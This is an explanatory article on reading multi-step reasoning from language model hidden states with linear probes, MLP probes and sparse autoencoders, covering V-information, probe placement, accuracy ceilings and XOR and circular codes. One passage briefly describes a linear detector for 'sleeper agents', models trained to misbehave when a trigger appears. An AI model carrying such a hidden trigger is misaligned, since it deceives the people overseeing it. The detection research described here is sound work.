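# Nonlinear probes and sparse autoencoders for reading multi-step reasoning that linear probes miss

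## What linear probes, MLP probes and sparse autoencoders can read

Probing tests what information a neural network carries partway through its computation. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers inside it at a chosen point, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of each input from those numbers. The network is not changed during this training. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs held out from its training, the recorded numbers carry information about that property. Alain and Bengio (2016) applied this method to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

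Researchers probe language models, often to look for intermediate results that a model computes but never writes down. The usual probe is linear. When it finds nothing, the alternatives include a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, which adds a hidden layer, and a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns from the model's internal numbers without any labels.

### Hidden states and a two-hop question

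A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector of numbers for every token position. That vector is a hidden state, written h, and it has d entries, typically thousands in a large model. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, write layer ℓ (leaving out normalisation) as

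$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP block, which is part of the model and not an MLP probe, transforms each position separately. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The model produces one hidden state per token at each layer, so a 15-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 600 hidden states. A probe usually reads one of them.

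Completing the prompt "The capital of the country where Shakira was born is" requires two inferences, or hops: from Shakira to Colombia, and from Colombia to Bogotá. Colombia, the intermediate result, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that takes both hops must represent it somewhere between the name and the output. But if Shakira and Bogotá appeared together often enough in the training text, the model may have learned to go directly from one to the other without representing Colombia.

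To look for the intermediate result, a researcher writes the same question about a few thousand people and records the hidden state on the last token of each name, for example at layer 20. The researcher labels each state with the person's country of birth, trains a probe on most of the people and tests it on the rest. The problem discussed below is that a linear probe can read the country well from a one-hop question but fail when the model has to combine hops.

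### The three tools

A linear probe for a choice among labels computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix W has one row per label. The row for Colombia is a direction in the space of hidden states, and Colombia's score is the dot product of that direction with h, plus Colombia's entry in b. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a numerical target, such as the running total in a sum, the researcher drops the softmax, and the probe becomes a linear regression.

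An MLP probe puts a layer of nonlinear units in between:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each hidden unit stays at zero on one side of a plane and grows steadily on the other. By adding up many of these units, the probe can form a decision boundary of almost any shape. Cybenko (1989) proved that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. Widths vary a lot in practice. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used 1,000 hidden units by default and as few as two.

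A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a different job. It rebuilds the hidden state from a dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\big].$$

The first line gives the encoder and decoder, and the second gives the training loss. The vector z is several times longer than h. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is the direction that feature contributes to the reconstructed state. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which drives most entries of z to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The loss uses total activation instead of the more direct count of active features because, as Barez and colleagues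 explain, the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. SAE training also usually fixes the decoder columns at unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match, without making z any sparser.

The dictionary is larger than d because models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions. This conjecture, known as superposition, holds that the concepts use slightly overlapping directions and that only a few of them matter for any one token.

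An SAE is trained without the country labels that a probe needs. After training, if a feature is active on texts about Colombian singers, towns and coffee, a researcher who inspects those texts may label it the Colombia feature.

An SAE's encoder has the same form as the first layer of an MLP probe, but its weights are learned from the reconstruction loss instead of from labels. A single SAE feature measures h along one direction and applies a threshold, so on its own it can draw only a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. Reading anything that a linear probe can't requires combining features.

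### Why linear probes became the default

Linear probes are used partly because they are convenient to train. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting softmax(Wh + b) with cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum and a bad result is not due to unlucky initialization. MLP probes don't have this guarantee. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 MLP probes for every number they reported and kept the one that did best on validation data.

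A more principled reason to use a linear probe is that it can compute little on its own. Hewitt and Liang warn that when a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To expose such probes, they devised control tasks with arbitrary labels that can only be memorised. A linear probe is much less able to learn a task this way, but it can still succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put linear probes on a handwritten-digit network before training it and found that test error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers, with most of the improvement coming at the first ReLU.

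The third reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. The length of h along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. If this is right, a linear probe is the natural tool for reading concepts.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that networks represent all their features linearly, and a weak form, that they represent some features linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both. Linear methods have recovered the latitude and longitude of places, the sentiment of film reviews and the truth of statements. The evidence against the strong form includes days of the week, which some language models arrange in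 a circle, and token position, which certain recurrent networks represent as nested shells.

These counterexamples limit linear probes to different degrees. When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear classifier can still identify the day even though no single direction represents it. Nested shells are harder for a linear probe because no plane separates an inner shell from one that surrounds it.

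Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues also review, report a finding closer to two-hop questions. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map connected a subject's hidden state to its related object when the pair often occurred together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. This did not hold for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same difference between these relations, although the models had learned both well. So a model may answer correctly even when no linear map connects the subject to the object.

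The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the nonlinear features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating each claim for one model, one location, one feature and one set of inputs. It makes sense to state negative results this way too, since a failed linear probe shows only that the probe failed at layer 20, on the last token of the name, for these particular questions.

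Neuroscientists trained decoders on brain recordings before anyone did so on language models, and many of them also favor linear decoders because they think these approximate what the next brain region can read. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, accept this as a reasonable proxy in many cases, but note that nearly all the steps between layers in language models are nonlinear. In a transformer, an MLP block first applies a linear map to the hidden state and then a nonlinearity, so the model can use information that a linear probe misses.

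### When is information absent?

Even when a probe fails to predict the country, the hidden state almost always holds some information about it, in the standard sense of "information".

The standard measure of information is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It sets no limit on the computation needed to infer the second from the first. The prompt names Shakira, and Shakira was born in Colombia, so the prompt determines the intermediate result. If different prompts lead to different hidden states, the hidden state h also determines it, so some function from h to the country must exist. If the name is a single token, this is true even of the input embedding, before the model has computed anything. It is not true at positions before the name. At the token "capital", the hidden state is the same for every person in the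 dataset, so no probe can do better than guessing from the base rates.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that if no two sentences produce the same vectors in BERT, an early language model, the vectors carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of assuming that a system has worked out whatever can be decoded from it. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify the objects in view, although the retina does not recognise objects.

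What is missing from Shannon's measure is the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put it in. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages reveal the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but to anyone who can only read plain text they are worthless. Xu and colleagues fix a class V of permitted predictors and ask how much the hidden state helps the best predictor in that class. For a target Y this is the V-information

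$$I_V(h \to Y) = \inf_{f \in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f \in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without the hidden state, when it can only guess from base rates. The second is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach with the hidden state, and V-information is the first term minus the second.

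Suppose the dataset has ten countries, all equally common. Guessing gives a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per question. If the best linear probe lowers the loss to 3.2 bits, the hidden state holds about 0.1 bits of information that a linear probe can use. If the best MLP probe of a given size lowers it to 0.8 bits, the same hidden state holds about 2.5 bits that MLP probes of that size can use. Both numbers are correct for their own class of probe. If V is the class of all possible functions, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, which here is the full 3.3 bits.

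Shannon's measure obeys the data processing inequality, which says that computing on data can never add information about anything else, so later layers can lose information about the input but never gain it. V-information can increase with computation. For example, decrypting a message makes it more useful to someone who can read only plain text. Probe results are consistent with this. On the image classifier ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio found that the validation error of their linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after an early block to 0.31 after the last one they list. The later layers had no new information about the image, but they had put the existing information into a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

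Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from a finite sample is probably close to the true value, within a margin that shrinks with more examples and grows as V becomes more flexible. An MLP probe therefore generally needs more labelled questions than a linear probe for the same confidence.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite lesson about probe size. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Any probe q gives a lower bound,

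$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation and the last term is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. Hence a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view the worry that a probe has "just learned the task" rests on a false contrast, since learning the task from R and finding the task's information in R are the same thing.

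The mathematics is right. A probe's score gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation, so a poor score never proves that the information is missing. But the amount of information is the wrong quantity to estimate when the question is about the model. As Pimentel and colleagues recognize, their theorem implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the network.

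Their experiments support this. They estimated how much information multilingual BERT holds about parts of speech in eleven languages. In only five did BERT score higher than simple word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. In several languages it scored lower, by 4.2% in Turkish. The true amount can't be lower, so the result reflects how hard it is to learn the ideal probe from finite data. They end by asking the field to define "ease of extraction", which they say no one had tried to do before, except possibly Xu and colleagues.

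The two positions serve different purposes. A strong probe is the right tool for testing whether information is gone, because its failure is stronger evidence of that than a linear probe's. A claim about what the model has worked out has to specify the class of probe.

### Four claims about an intermediate result

The words "the model represents Colombia" can stand for at least four different claims.

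- The country is *recoverable* if some probe of a stated class predicts it from the hidden state on held-out data.
- It is *linearly readable* if a linear probe can do so.
- It is *computed by the model* if the hidden state carries the country in a form that the model produced, so that the probe did not have to derive it from the name.
- It is *used by the model* if changing the representation of the country changes later behaviour as its meaning predicts. Replace Colombia with Peru inside the hidden state, and the answer should move from Bogotá to Lima.

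If a linear probe can read a target, the target is recoverable from the representation, but little else follows automatically. By doing the last inference itself, a probe may recover a target that the model never computed. Barez and colleagues describe this as the difference between a property that is computable from a representation and one that the representation encodes. The risk depends on the task. A probe that was not trained on examples about Shakira cannot look up where she was born, though it may guess from the sound of her name. But in a calculation such as (3 + 4) × 2, an MLP probe that receives the 3 and the 4 can learn to add them to get 7, and will then output the correct intermediate sum on new problems whether or not the model computed it.

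A model also may not use a result it has computed, since a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In an experiment that Ivanova and colleagues cite, probes decoded a property that the researchers had added at random to half of the inputs and that was irrelevant to the task. Conversely, a model can use a result that no linear probe reads.

Some purposes need only the weakest claim. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector, a single linear direction, separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Such a detector has to be accurate, but it need not show how the model arrives at the behaviour. Claiming that a model reasons through Colombia to reach Bogotá, however, requires evidence that it computed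 the country and used it.

### What a failed linear probe can mean

A linear probe that cannot find the country leaves several explanations open, and more than one may hold at once.

- The model never computed the country. It may have gone straight from the name to the capital, or it may not be able to answer the question at all.
- The model computed the country in a form that no linear map can read. This is the only explanation on the list that an MLP probe on the same hidden states is designed to test.
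- The country is somewhere else: at another layer, on another token, or spread over several positions when the probe reads one.
- The labels describe the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues (2023), as Lee and colleagues recount, trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello and got 62 to 75% when the labels were "black" and "white". With "my stone" and "your stone" the accuracy rose to 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is only in combination with whose turn it is, and that combination is what the linear probe could not supply. A simpler version of the same fault arises when the model has a wrong belief. If it places Shakira's birth in Spain, a probe that correctly reads Spain gets marked as wrong.
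- The probe itself is at fault. A hidden state with 4,000 entries and a training set of 500 people leave a linear probe ample room to fit accidents of the sample and then fail on everyone else.

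## Checking that the linear probe's failure is real

A researcher can use linear probes alone to test most explanations for the failure other than nonlinear coding and badly chosen labels. The researcher can train the probes on other tokens and layers, on several tokens at once, and on more examples, and can work out the highest possible score.

The first thing to check is how often the model answers correctly. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models built like GPT-2 on facts about invented people ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on questions that chain two, three or four of these facts. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. A model trained on 20,000 two-hop questions answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Four-hop reasoning needed far more training questions. A model trained on a million four-hop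 questions got 6.3% of new ones right, and one trained on two million got all of them right. If a probe fails to find the whole chain in the 6.3% model, the most likely reason is that the model never learned to compute it.

### Token position

The probe in the Shakira example reads the hidden state on the last token of her name. That choice would probably have failed in the successful four-hop model of Yao and colleagues. They trained linear probes at every layer and token, with a separate probe for each of the four people along the chain, the last of whom is the answer. The probes were trained on 2,400 questions and tested on 600. Each chose between 100 people, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. The probes could consistently read all four people only at the last token, the blank space after "Answer:". When Yao and colleagues overwrote the hidden states on tokens between the name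 and that space with states from another question, the model's answer hardly changed, so weak probes don't fully explain the low scores there.

Other models keep intermediate results elsewhere. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run the same few layers repeatedly. Each prompt gives a starting entity followed by a chain of relations, one per token, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. Linear probes on single tokens found each intermediate entity at the relation that produces it. But at the position where the model answers, the starting entity and the intermediate entities, excluding the last one, were rarely the output layer's top prediction (at most 6.7% of chains).

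The order of the prompt may explain the difference. In the looped models' prompts, the chain starts at the first token, so the model can apply each relation as it arrives. The questions from Yao and colleagues list the relations first and the person last, so the model can't apply the relations until the name appears. The Shakira prompt has a similar problem because at the last token of her name the model has seen only "The capital of the country where Shakira", which could continue with "was born" or "lives". A probe at that token tests for a country of birth before the prompt has specified that relation. The token "born" or the final "is" would be a better place to start.

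Intermediate results can even appear at meaningless tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and put a row of dots between the question and the answer. They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and needs no training. The first number appeared mostly on the early dots, the second on later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. This is a good reason to score probes separately on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, since pooling them can make a readable result look only partly readable.

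### Pooling over tokens

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in its chain of thought before it answers, and often nobody knows which of them a probe should read. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they used DeepSeek-R1's hidden states partway through its reasoning to predict which of four options it would finally choose on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Redux. The best linear probe, which read one token, was right 31.85% of the time, with chance at about 28%. An attention probe at the same layer was right 87.98% of the time. The linear result alone would have suggested that the model had not yet settled on an answer. Both figures are averages over all points in the reasoning.

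An attention probe reads the hidden states h₁ to h_T of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form it learns a vector q that scores each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and applies a linear readout to the weighted average:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t + b\Big).$$

Suppose the model's choice is readable on only one token in fifty, perhaps where a sentence ends. A linear probe applied to any of the other forty-nine fails, but an attention probe can learn a q that gives nearly all the weight to the informative tokens. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probe on randomly chosen prefixes of the reasoning so that it would work at any point, not just at the end.

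The gain of 56 percentage points is very little evidence of nonlinear coding within one hidden state. When T = 1 in the formula, the only weight is 1 and the attention probe reduces to softmax(Wh + b), the linear probe, so it has no extra power on a single hidden state. Its nonlinearity is in how it weights the tokens, and it reads the result with one linear map. Most likely, some tokens carried the answer in a linearly readable form. The probe may instead have added up faint evidence from many tokens, none of which carried the answer clearly. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can train an ordinary linear probe on only the tokens that get the most weight.

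Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, and they concluded that their real probe was reading out information and not computing the answer itself. This control is weak because no probe, however powerful, can predict held-out answers after training on labels unrelated to them. Another of their tests, which cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, gives better evidence. On MMLU-Redux, these forced answers also matched the model's final choice far better than chance from the beginning of the reasoning. So the model could already produce the answer at points where the linear probe was close to guessing.

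### Layer

Since the right layer can depend on the token, the safest search trains a separate probe for every combination of the two. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did this on a three-layer model that produces six vectors, known as latent thoughts, in place of a written chain of thought. The task starts from a number s₁ and updates it with each new input:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

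For a sequence length of seven, their design has 896 linear probes, one for each target at each position and at each of four depths. They used only questions the model had answered correctly.

On two-hop questions, the intermediate result became readable after the second layer, at the token just before the latent thoughts. Linear probes could then decode it from all six latent thoughts with accuracy near 1, compared with 0.02 for guessing. On questions with four or more hops, the probes and the logit lens reliably found only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. The search covered the input tokens as well as the latent thoughts, so a wrong choice of token or layer is unlikely to explain why the earlier results weren't found.

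The arithmetic provides a better explanation. Multiplying modulo 50 by an input that shares a factor with 50 merges different states. Multiplying by 10, for example, maps the 50 possible values onto just five. After such a step, much of the earlier history no longer affects the answer, so the model doesn't need to keep it. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with the prime number 41, so that no input merged states, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and the logit lens could no longer find even the last intermediate result. For longer chains, their missing intermediate results therefore probably reflect what the model did, although nonlinear probes could still test this.

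In the looped transformers, each pass through the layers makes more of the chain readable. For ten-hop chains, Massoli and colleagues counted how many intermediate entities, starting from the first, their linear probes read correctly and with high confidence before the first failure. In one model the most common count was one after the first pass, three after the second, five or six after the third and eight after the fourth. A probe for the fifth entity would usually fail after two passes and succeed after three. The last pass is not always the best one to probe, because in a second model, trained with a varying number of passes, earlier entities became harder to read as later ones became readable.

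In ordinary pretrained models, later hops can appear in earlier layers than the hops they depend on, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a different prompt and checks what the model then writes. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they recorded the earliest layer from which they could decode each entity at the last token. The averages were about layer 19 for the first entity, 13 for the second, 6 for the third and 4 for the final answer, the reverse of the order in which the hops depend on one another. Text generated from such early layers is noisy, but after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful matches, the final answer at the last token still appeared in earlier layers than the first intermediate entity did at the subject's name. They saw no such inversion on two-hop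 questions, so a layer that works for two-hop questions is a poor guide to where to look on four-hop ones.

Searching over many tokens and layers can make a useless probe appear to beat chance. With ten equally common countries and 200 test people, a useless probe has an expected score of 10%, but the best of 600 would score about 17% by luck if their errors were independent. Choosing the token and layer on validation data and reporting the score on a separate test set avoids this problem. Boppana and colleagues reported the layer with the best test accuracy. That hardly matters for a score of 88%, but it makes the linear probe's small lead over chance even less meaningful.

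### Training data and settings

If a hidden state has d entries and the training set has no more than d + 1 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any two-way labelling of them perfectly, including a random one. A probe that gets 100% in training and chance on held-out people therefore has too little data or too little regularisation, and its failure is not yet evidence about the model. If the training set is many times larger than d and the probe cannot fit it, then either no linear map can fit the labels or the optimiser stopped too early. Between these two cases, a researcher can train on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If held-out accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, more examples will probably help.

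The studies above differ a lot in how much training data they used. Yao and colleagues had about 24 training questions for each of their 100 labels, with 768 entries in each hidden state. That was enough at the last token, where the signal was strong, but it might not be enough to detect a weaker one. Massoli and colleagues trained on 52,800 chains for one of their models. The sample size that matters is the number of separate questions, so ten thousand hidden states from the same hundred questions count as only a hundred. All the states from one question belong on the same side of the split between training and test.

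Sometimes no more questions are available. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has only 198, so Boppana and colleagues applied the attention probe they had trained on MMLU-Redux to it unchanged. The probe scored 67.77% on DeepSeek-R1, and 67.78% after further training on 19 GPQA questions.

A probe can fail because of its training settings alone. When Boppana and colleagues tuned their attention probe, it scored 87.98% with a learning rate of 0.001 but 25.49%, which is below chance, with a rate of 0.00001 and all other settings the same. They then trained the linear probe with the settings that had suited the attention probe, so poor tuning may account for some of its shortfall. Even with a convex loss, training can stop long before it reaches the minimum, so it helps to continue until the loss stops falling. Smaller models had problems beyond the learning rate. On a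 14-billion-parameter version of R1, attention probes at some layers worked early in the reasoning but those at most layers failed, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that unstable training was the cause.

### The highest accuracy any observer could reach

In many tasks the input does not fully determine the answer, so the best possible score is below 1 and a score of 0.85 may not be a partial failure.

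Suppose a model watches an opponent play 15 rounds of a game. A fair opponent plays A with probability 0.5 in each round and a biased one with probability 0.8, and the two types are equally common. The probe has to tell which type the model is facing. All the evidence lies in k, the number of times the opponent played A, and the odds in favour of the biased type are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{15-k} = 1.6^{k} \times 0.4^{15-k}.$$

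The odds that the opponent is biased are 0.28 at k = 9 and 1.13 at k = 10, so the best rule is to guess "biased" at ten or more A's. A fair opponent plays fewer than ten A's 84.9% of the time, and a biased one plays ten or more 93.9% of the time, so this rule is right 89.4% of the time on average. No probe can do better on average, and neither can the model. A probe with 85% accuracy has already gained 35 of the possible 39.4 percentage points over guessing, which leaves very little for an MLP probe to add. Accuracy well above 89.4% on a large test set would suggest that the labels had leaked into the input.

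The ceiling also depends on where the probe reads. After five rounds, the best rule is to guess "biased" if there have been four or more A's, and that rule is right only 77% of the time.

Adding hops changes the ceiling again. Let the model watch several opponents, 15 rounds each, and ask whether an odd number of them are biased. To answer, it has to judge each opponent and update a running result, so each opponent adds a step. The best strategy is to make the best guess about each opponent and combine the guesses. If each guess is right with probability a, the answer for n opponents is right with probability

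$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)^n.$$

The table compares this ceiling with the scores of an imaginary probe. Guessing gives 50% in every row.

| Opponents | Highest possible accuracy | Probe accuracy | Share of possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 81% | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 74% | 72% | 90% |

The probe recovers about nine-tenths of what is available at each hop count, but a researcher who sees its scores without the ceilings will see a steady decline and might conclude that linear probes lose track of the reasoning as it gets longer. With a different second step, the probe can have no room to beat the floor. For example, if the question is what a single opponent will play next, the best guess is always A, which is right 65% of the time. Knowing the opponent's type for certain would not raise that figure, and a probe that ignores the hidden state reaches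 it too. Each hop count therefore needs its own ceiling and floor before anyone compares accuracies.

In factual and arithmetic questions the prompt normally determines the answer, so the ceiling in this sense is 100%. The model's own mistakes can set a second limit. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3 got about 24% of the two-number sums right, even with the dots. A probe that read the model's own sum perfectly would also score about 24% against the true sums. Models tend to make more mistakes on longer chains, so this limit usually falls with each hop as well. Boppana and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's own answer as the label.

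However, there is a limit to how accurately any probe can predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may reach different answers from the same early point in its reasoning. One could estimate this limit by restarting the model many times from that point and counting how often it gives its most common answer, but Boppana and colleagues note that this can take too much computation for models of this size. Without that estimate, the probe's drop from 88% on MMLU-Redux to 68% on GPQA-Diamond is hard to interpret. The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux and may have transferred badly. But forced answers on GPQA-Diamond also began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the model often had not settled on an answer early in its reasoning.

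## How information can be present and invisible to a linear probe

If a probe still fails after these checks, the hidden state may hold the target in a form that no linear map can read. Examples with only two or three numbers per hidden state show how this happens.

### Exclusive-or

The model observes several opponents and has to output whether an odd number of them are biased. Suppose it has classified two opponents and stores the results in two entries of its hidden state, x₁ and x₂, each +1 for "biased" and −1 for "fair". The answer is yes if exactly one opponent is biased, which is the exclusive-or of the two results. The product x₁x₂ gives this answer because it is −1 when the results differ and +1 when they agree.

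| x₁ | x₂ | Product | Sum | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read either judgement perfectly, but not the answer. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The scores of the two points where the judgements agree add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two points where they differ. To get all four points right, the probe would need a positive total for one pair and a negative total for the other, which is impossible because the totals are equal. The best it can do is get three of the four right, or 75%, for example by answering "agree" only when both opponents are biased.

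Logistic regression doesn't even find that line. When the four combinations are equally common, its loss is lowest with all weights at zero, where the probe gives both answers a probability of 0.5 at every point. The linear V-information is therefore zero, although the answer has one bit of entropy. Real samples are rarely perfectly balanced, and small imbalances can change the score. On a balanced test set, the probe scores 25% if one combination was slightly too common in training, because it gets only that combination right, and 75% if one was slightly too rare.

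Two hidden ReLU units solve the problem:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|.$$

This equals 2 when the judgements agree and 0 when they differ, so an MLP probe only has to apply a threshold at 1. An SAE that learned a separate feature for each of the four points would also make the answer linearly readable.

Here the model hasn't combined the judgements, so the MLP probe does the last step itself. If the model had written the product into a third entry of the hidden state, a linear probe could have read it.

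A linear probe does even worse with more opponents. If the hidden state stores each judgement separately, the best linear score for "an odd number are biased" is 75% for two or three opponents, 69% for four and 62% for ten. This decline is in addition to the falling ceiling calculated earlier.

### Rings

A linear probe also fails when one class surrounds the other. Suppose the negative examples lie on a circle of radius 1 and the positive examples on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The best line just touches the inner circle. It classifies all the negatives correctly but only a third of the positives, so its accuracy is 67% if the classes are equally common. Logistic regression again learns zero weights, because both classes have the same average position.

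The squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², is 1 for every negative and 4 for every positive, so it separates the classes completely. A quadratic probe can use this distance because it is a linear classifier that receives the squares and pairwise products of the entries as well as the entries themselves. It also solves the exclusive-or, because x₁x₂ is one of the products. Its loss is still convex, and its weights show which products matter, which is hard to see in an MLP probe. However, a hidden state with 4,000 entries has about eight million squares and products, so in practice researchers first reduce the state to the ten or so directions along which the states vary most. The quadratic probe will miss a target that lies outside those directions.

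A ring can be as simple as three clusters on a line, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Suppose a question asks whether two people were born in the same year, and the hidden state stores both years as numbers. The difference between them is zero when the answer is yes and can be far from zero in either direction when the answer is no. A linear probe can read both years, but no single threshold on their difference separates yes from no.

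### Circular codes

When a model arranges labels in a circle, a linear probe may read one property of the label and miss another. If the digits 0 to 9 are placed at 36-degree intervals on a circle of radius 1, a linear probe can pick out any one of them. Along the direction that points at 3, for example, the digit 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.81, and all the others score less, so a threshold of 0.9 separates 3 from the rest.

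A linear probe cannot separate odd digits from even ones, because they alternate around the circle and a line can only cut the circle into two arcs. The best line classifies six of the ten digits correctly. The odd digits and the even digits also have the same average position, so the weights of a logistic regression stay at zero. Even a quadratic probe learns nothing, since a polynomial in the two coordinates needs degree five to change sign as often as the labels do. A researcher can work out the parity from the output of a linear probe that names the digit, but that adds a nonlinear step after the probe.

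Combining two circular codes produces the pattern that multi-step tasks often show. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", suppose the hidden state holds the starting day as an angle α on one circle and the number of days to add as an angle β on another. The answer lies at the angle α + β, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A linear probe can use the sines and cosines but cannot multiply them. If all input combinations are equally common, the average hidden state is the same for each of the seven answers, so the trained probe's accuracy is one in seven, the same as chance. It can still read both inputs perfectly. Once the model represents the answer on a separate circle, a linear probe can read the answer too.

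Engels and colleagues (2025) found circles representing days and months in the hidden states of language models, using prompts like the one above and "Six months from November is". When they moved a hidden state along the circle, the model's output changed as predicted, which is evidence that the model uses the circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a richer code for whole numbers in three mid-sized language models. It combines a linear part that grows with the number and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add two numbers by combining their codes into the code for the sum. The circle that repeats every two numbers has one position for even numbers and one for odd, so a linear probe should be able to read parity from these models. Whether a linear probe can read a property from a circular code therefore depends on which circles the model has.

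### When linear probes can read an exclusive-or

Large models often make an exclusive-or linearly readable even when they have no obvious use for it. Samuel Marks reports this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a LessWrong post. He ran the experiment to refute a claim by another researcher, Rohin Shah, but ended up agreeing with him.

Marks used true and false statements about which country a city is in. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and half contained "not". The exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" has no natural meaning, but linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the final full stop, predicted it with near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes scored at most 75%, which is the best a line can do on the four-point example. So the result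 depends on what the model learned in training.

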